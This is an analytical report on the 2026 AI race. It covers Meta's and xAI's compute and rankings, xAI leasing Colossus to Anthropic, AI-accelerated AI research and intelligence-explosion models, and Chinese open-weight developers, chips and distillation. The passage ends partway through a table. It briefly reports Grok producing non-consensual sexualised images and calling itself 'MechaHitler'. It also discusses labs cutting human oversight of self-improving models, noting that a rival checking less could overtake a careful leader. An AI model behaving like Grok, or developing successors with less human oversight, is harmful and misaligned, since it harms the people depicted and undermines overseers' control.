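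By August an updated Muse Spark scored 54, against 61 for the leading model, Claude Opus 5, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model", and Muse Wonder Full. It had trained both at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

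The gap looked much wider later that month, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of it, and coding and science make up half. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests, but its overall score can't have been higher than 50, at least 8 points behind the leader. Meta had admitted in April that its models were weak at coding and long tasks, and the new index gives more weight to such work and is harder to train for. Meta does better on value for money. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), in mid-November it was the only company besides OpenAI and Anthropic with a model that no rival beat on both score and cost.

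### xAI builds Colossus and rents it out

Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than three years after its founding, and that about 550,000 of them were in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Second Thoughts credits the company with building them in record time. By June 2026 xAI's data centres had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and it planned to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year and reach about 10 gigawatts a year after that, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд/год* (2026).

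xAI also had its own audience through the social network X, which offers xAI's chatbot, Grok. In February 2026 it merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in a $1.25 trillion deal, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). This gave it access to the income of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. But important staff kept leaving, and Second Thoughts writes that Grok was best known for contradicting Musk, making sexualised pictures of women without their consent and briefly calling itself "MechaHitler".

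In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. If the whole fee paid for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour. The true price is lower because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

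The companies later enlarged the deal. Payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and Anthropic can give 90 days' notice only after fixed periods that run into January and March 2027, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026).

Second Thoughts took the lease as a sign that xAI couldn't use its own data centre, but SpaceX's prospectus describes training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out other capacity. SpaceX's later deals suggest that renting became a business in its own right. Each month, Google agreed to pay $920 million, the AI developer Reflection AI $150 million and an unnamed AI company $1.11 billion. By September, SpaceX's finance chief put the rental contracts at $41.1 billion a year.

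SpaceX's AI revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from rent (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $5 billion. One of Grok's main competitors was therefore paying for a large part of xAI's expansion.

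### Why neither took the lead

The two companies had very different amounts of hardware when their models drew level in August 2026.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 2.3 million owned, perhaps half of it for frontier AI | 600,000 to 700,000 used |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | $16.4 billion (SpaceX's spending on AI) |
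| Own audience | 3.64 billion people a day | Users of X |
| Best model's score, August 2026 | 54 | 54 |

Even without the chips it used for advertising, Meta probably had more compute than xAI. Compute therefore explains little about their relative positions, and other factors must help explain why neither led.

A late start does not explain Meta's position, because the company was already on its fourth generation of Llama when its models disappointed. It might explain xAI's, though xAI has not closed the gap over time. xAI had a model in the top three of a leaderboard in 2024, and two years later it shared third place among American labs. The two rankings differ, but a company held back only by its starting date should have gained more ground.

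Poor organisation is a better explanation for Meta. Second Thoughts blames "dysfunction and leadership churn", and Meta's results improved sharply after it reorganised, under the same chief executive and with the same advertising income. The tenfold saving in compute is the best evidence that methods, rather than a shortage of chips, had held Meta back. But new researchers arrived along with the new structure, so the improvement alone doesn't show which mattered more. Organisation would be the better explanation if teams made up mostly of Meta's earlier staff improved as much as teams made up mostly of recruits.

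Meta's experience also shows how slowly money turns into talent. Meta released Muse Spark about ten months after the Scale deal, and Muse Wonder another six months later. Some recruits had left by December 2025, according to the Saudi news site Sabq. Sequoia points out that AI researchers, unlike many athletes, have no long contracts to stop a rival from hiring them away. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed ahead of Meta through more than a year of this bidding, which suggests that much of a lab's skill lies in teams and shared methods that a rival can't acquire by hiring one person at a time. At xAI, compute grew while important staff left. If talent is the main constraint there, Grok should fall further behind some months after each wave of departures, even as Colossus 2 expands.

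How well a product suits the people a company already reaches explains sales better than test scores do. Like Google's consumer products, Meta's and xAI's apps are a poor way to win the programmers and businesses that pay most for AI. Meta is now trying a product that suits its audience. In September it launched a personal agent, also called Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how the agent carries out errands such as shopping and booking, either in its own app or in WhatsApp. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks. But Muse needs so much compute that Meta has not yet launched it globally, even though the company has a tenth of the world's supply. Zuckerberg wants the agent to stay free for most people, so Meta has to pay for the chips before fees from businesses and heavy users cover the cost.

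Sales of Muse Wonder to businesses could help distinguish this explanation from the others. If companies did not buy the model even though it matched its rivals on private tests, the problem would lie in Meta's sales channels or reputation. The model's weaker result on the revised index suggests that the laboratory also still trails its rivals.

### A place among the few, and a price for spare chips

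Either company is a failure only by a very high standard. Second Thoughts counted Meta and xAI among only five companies that could afford a leading model. In spring 2026 it saw "no obvious reason to believe" that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model. Within months Meta was two points from the top of one version of a major index. Advertising income had paid for Meta's second attempt after Llama 4, much as it paid for Google's after Bard.

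Both companies also put pressure on the leaders' prices. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per test task and Grok 4.5 cost $0.31, while Claude Fable 5 scored higher but cost $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Compute on this scale may therefore be enough to get a company near the front but not into the lead. Getting near the front may not even require quite so much compute, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 57 in August, above both companies' models.

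Owning the chips also limits the financial loss from failure. By May 2026 the rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, so xAI could earn money by renting out computers that its own researchers might have used less well. But renting them to Anthropic weakened xAI's relative position. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and xAI about 650,000, a ratio of 1.8. Moving the 300,000 in Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic raises the ratio to 4.3. xAI can rebuild its share, and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million, but it needs its tenants to help pay for the expansion. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get the chips back for Grok after 90 days but would lose about a third of its revenue.

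## AI that speeds up AI research: whether it widens the leader's margin

Meta needed more than a year and billions of dollars to get back towards the frontier by hiring researchers. A developer whose models can do research can also add researchers by running more copies of a model. It puts each new model to work inside the company before customers can use it. Its staff then run more experiments and find improvements sooner, so the next model comes earlier. That model is a better researcher, and the process repeats.

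AI researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which each AI system develops its own successor without people. No developer has achieved this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Earlier technologies rarely sped up their own development. A better aircraft engine, for example, doesn't design the next one. Computers did help engineers design better computers, but people still had to supply the ideas, and rivals could buy the same machines. AI could supply the ideas too, and its developer can keep the best version to itself for a while. In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all the hundredfold gaps came from AI speeding up AI research. That speedup explains little of OpenAI and Anthropic's current lead, however, because AI tools were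 too weak to affect research much until recently, according to Second Thoughts.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic has published a lot about its own use of AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. By autumn, staff using the best internal model put the figure at 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

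In Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the core of the business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, and Anthropic's list takes up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the loop will close. It is better evidence of what Anthropic expects from its rivals, since failing to close the loop would make Anthropic lose only if a rival succeeded.

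According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic added in an amended filing that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated, AI-driven progress, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it.

### More code and faster research

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and it thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff reported. Such surveys are unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

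Even a perfect count of code would not measure research progress, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 16 weeks, half spent writing code and half spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes nine weeks, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

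Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Choosing the goal is harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.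 Good researchers still have better judgement than the models, and that part of the work has sped up least.

To measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimate that since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

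A doubling is far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported. The estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval implies, because other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Still, the estimate exceeded some close observers' forecasts. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

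Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. They could therefore miss the early stages of a leader pulling away.

### When progress speeds up by itself

Improvements to AI can make it better at finding further improvements, but each one tends to be harder to find than the last. The pace of research keeps rising, rather than doubling once, only if the first effect outweighs the second. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, works out the condition for this when AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, which covers algorithms, training methods and everything else that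 isn't hardware.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that requires 18, it takes four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take eight months, so in theory efficiency would become infinite. In practice, physical limits would slow progress first.

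The dividing line is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice the work of the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. At r = 1 the pace is steady. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 37% less time. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

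Estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a median of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which researchers with a fixed stock would lack. Both adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

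*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reaches a similar median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 60%. Full automation would also initially raise the pace of progress to between 2 and 32 times that of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. A leader could gain a lot from that jump even if progress slowed afterwards.

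### Whether compute is the bottleneck

AI can multiply research labour quickly, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI therefore treat research effort as a product of both. They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of software = (research effort)^λ ÷ (software level)^β

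Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of language-model software grew at about 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending. This gives

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

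That return assumes that labour and compute grow together. If AI multiplies only the labour, and the two inputs combine in what economists call Cobb-Douglas form, only labour's share of the return remains, so the return falls by two thirds, to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill find that the same cut takes all their estimates below 1, including some higher ones based on counts of published papers. If research can't keep growing without more of both inputs, an explosion won't occur, whatever the value of r.

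How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how easily labour can stand in for compute. Let L and K be labour and compute as multiples of their starting amounts, with weights of one third and two thirds. With easy substitution (an elasticity of 2), research output is

(⅓ × √L + ⅔ × √K)²

With hard substitution (an elasticity of 0.5), it is

1 ÷ (⅓ ÷ L + ⅔ ÷ K)

| Change in inputs | Easy substitution | Cobb-Douglas | Hard substitution |
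|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 times the labour | 16 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times the labour | 126 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 times the labour, 4 times the compute | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

With hard substitution, no amount of AI labour can raise research output by more than half unless compute also grows. Suppose the leader's better models give it 100 times its original research labour, while a rival has 10 times that original amount but twice the leader's compute. With easy substitution, the leader produces 16 times its original output and the rival produces 4 times that baseline. With hard substitution, the rival moves ahead, with 2.7 times the baseline against the leader's 1.5. A lead in models can therefore compound only if AI labour can readily substitute for compute. Otherwise the advantage passes to whoever has the most compute.

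Eth and Davidson think researchers could get round much of the compute bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With plenty of AI labour, researchers could also check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But past researchers may have found many of their improvements only because each new generation of hardware let them try things at a new scale. A fixed stock of chips would remove that source of easy discoveries.

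The largest models take months to train, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

The measurements at Anthropic don't show which of these views is right. If its staff were 12 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas formula would predict research about 2.3 times as fast with the same compute. That is close to METR's estimate, but self-reports are too unreliable for the match to be a real test. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's compute was growing very fast during the period METR studied, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct experiment that would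 randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discovered.

### A lead in time and a lead in capability

An acceleration that reaches every developer at once leaves their order unchanged, so the leader gains only if it speeds up first.

Suppose two developers each double the efficiency of their software every six months, which is roughly the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years. If the leader is three months ahead, its software is 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as efficient as the follower's. Suppose a new model then makes the leader's research four times as fast, so its efficiency doubles every six weeks. How much the leader's margin changes depends on when the follower gets a comparable tool.

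| When the follower speeds up | Lead in time afterwards | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | about 3 weeks | 1.4 times |
| One month later | about 6 weeks | 2 times |
| Three months later | 3 months | 4 times |
| Not within a year | nearly 10 months after a year | about 90 times after a year |

A follower that gets no outside help needs three months to build a model as good as the one that sped up the leader. It then speeds up too and remains three months behind. But both now make as much progress in three months as they used to make in a year, so the leader's advantage has grown from 1.4 times to 4 times. Customers compare the models on sale on a given day, so a three-month delay they once barely noticed could become a reason to switch.

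In this example the advantage compounds only while the leader is fast and the follower is still slow. Once both work at the new pace, the ratio stays at 4. It would grow again with each new model that brought another speed-up, even if the follower always remained three months behind. The advantage therefore keeps growing only if research keeps accelerating, so the question is again whether r is above 1.

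So far the leader hasn't widened its margin. In the year to November 2026, while Anthropic's rate of progress apparently doubled, first place in the main model rankings kept changing hands. Those rankings leave out unreleased models, so a hidden gap is possible. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which might suggest that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals. But METR offers two explanations that both concern measurement. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

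### Release, leakage and rivals' tools

The leader's gain depends on how long it has the better tool to itself. One of the internal models that METR examined finished training in July 2026, and Anthropic had still not released it when METR finished its work at the end of October. That is roughly three months of private use, the same length as the whole lead in the example.

A company that depends on its newest models for revenue loses sales if it holds one back, but releasing it gives rivals a research tool. Each new version of Claude that Anthropic sells to Google DeepMind's engineers also speeds up work on Gemini. A developer can compromise by selling a restricted version. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic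 Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic presents such limits as a safety measure, but they also preserve part of its head start.

Rivals can copy methods as well as buy models. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said explaining what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If a written report could reveal that much, so could an employee who changes jobs. Ho and Whitfill add that developers take many ideas from academic research, which is open to all of them. Automation could make secrets easier to keep, since a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer who might leave, but more of the company's knowledge would be stored in files that a thief could copy.

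The follower may not need to buy or copy the leader's tools if it is building the same ones. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. It sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement in spring 2026 that drew researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million for the same goal. Second Thoughts expects early access to the best coding agents to help both OpenAI and Anthropic. AI that speeds up AI research could then widen their lead over everyone else while doing little to separate them from each other.

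A leader may also decide not to run the loop at full speed. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea. But Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it thinks a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company led. It also told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. As long as people have to check the work, they limit its speed, and a rival willing to check less could overtake a more careful leader even if the leader had the better model.

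## Chinese and open-weight developers: keeping up with far less compute

A leader whose AI speeds up its own research gains little if rivals can soon match the results. Chinese developers have a small fraction of the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic, and American law restricts their access to the best chips. Yet their best models, most of which are open-weight, have stayed within months of the frontier.

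### Five developers and their chips

DeepSeek, which grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer, is the best known of these developers. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, four months after OpenAI announced its first such model, o1. Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20% within days, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes models under its own name. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which ranges from small models for cheap hardware to very large ones that it sometimes keeps closed.

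In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.3 billion, so the two Chinese companies together spent less than $730 million. Epoch AI doesn't make this comparison for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and may have far more compute, so the tenfold gap may not apply to all five companies.

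Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship chips such as Nvidia's H100 to China. Chinese developers have partly avoided this restriction by renting chips in other countries, and many of China's own AI data centres contain smuggled chips, according to Second Thoughts. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic had about 1,600 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Some operators that already supply such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

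Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025, but it expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all overseas access. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's next Ascend will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Matching one Rubin on arithmetic alone would take 25 of these Ascend chips.

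Huawei's chips also have to work reliably through long training runs, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether they can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to export controls.

### How far behind they are

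Analysts measure the lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

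The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason open-weight models trail.

Most other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of these measures. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks whose questions are public with those whose questions are private.

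| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Length of task, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
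| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The trend depends heavily on the starting point. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap was largest a month earlier, at nearly ten months, when DeepSeek released V3. One important release can change the measured lag by months.

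### Why the practical lag is longer

Developers can train for public benchmarks deliberately, or do so by accident when they collect web pages that contain the questions. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which probably explains much of the longer lag on those tests. Second Thoughts also argues that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use. In an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, but tenth on an index closer to practical work.

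The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to Mozilla. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, scoring 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Tom's Hardware attributes the change partly to new tests, including one of how often models invent answers, and partly to better American models.

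Customers may also be unable to run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

All these lags start from a model's public release, so they leave out any time during which a leader uses a model privately.

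A lag matters less to customers who only need a good enough model. RedMonk suggests the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard, and thinks open-weight models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. By that estimate, those customers waited five to eight months, and they don't have to wait again unless their needs change.

### Three ways to make up for missing chips

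A new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this test to original research, copying and distillation.

A shortage of compute gives researchers a reason to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it produces text, and GRPO, which trains a model by trial and error using less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), matches models three to four times as large.

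But the leaders can also look for ways to use less compute, and they have more chips for experiments, which take up most of AI laboratories' compute. They also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute as training runs get larger. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster, if anything.

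Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that large-scale training gives no lasting advantage, citing DeepSeek R1's reported training cost of under $6 million. But the cost of a training run doesn't include the experiments that made it possible, and DeepSeek published its methods, so richer rivals could use them too.

Copying can be quick because a follower that knows something works can skip much of the search. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But even a developer that learned a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders also copy from followers, and researchers move in both directions. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more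 compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the compute that research requires.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. DeepSeek, for example, trained Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. This cut the basic training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on one science test and by far more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses, from a broader range of evidence, that distillation makes compute several times more effective.

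Small models can learn only part of what a larger one can do. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also be weak at skills that benchmarks don't cover. Followers still have to do their own trial-and-error training to build good reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches together probably narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, though a large breakthrough could change that.

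### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

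The February figures suggest that distillation could have helped MiniMax more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would have produced only a little over 1 billion tokens. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies' models, but the exchanges Anthropic detected can explain little of its progress.

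An American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

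Distillation is legal in itself, and American developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had become common in industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

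Recent delays suggest that distillation matters. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but better safeguards against distillation delayed it, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, as The Business Times reports. The delay was under way before the new chip rule, so the rule could hardly have caused it, though it may prolong it. Moonshot also slowed down and began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, according to another source. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore protect their own models and still lose part of the benefit if a rival sells a nearly equal model with weaker safeguards.

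Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because developers need advanced chips to do it on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is consistent with Epoch AI's evidence that small models can't learn everything a larger one can do.

### Why more compute buys less

Followers could also catch up because each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a rapidly growing lead in compute will eventually give little advantage. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their scaling law is

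L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where L is the loss and C is the number of operations used in training. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The part above 1.7 falls by only 30% each time compute rises tenfold.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Better hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000 on each model, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

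| Years | Frontier developer's compute relative to the meek one's | Meek loss | Frontier loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
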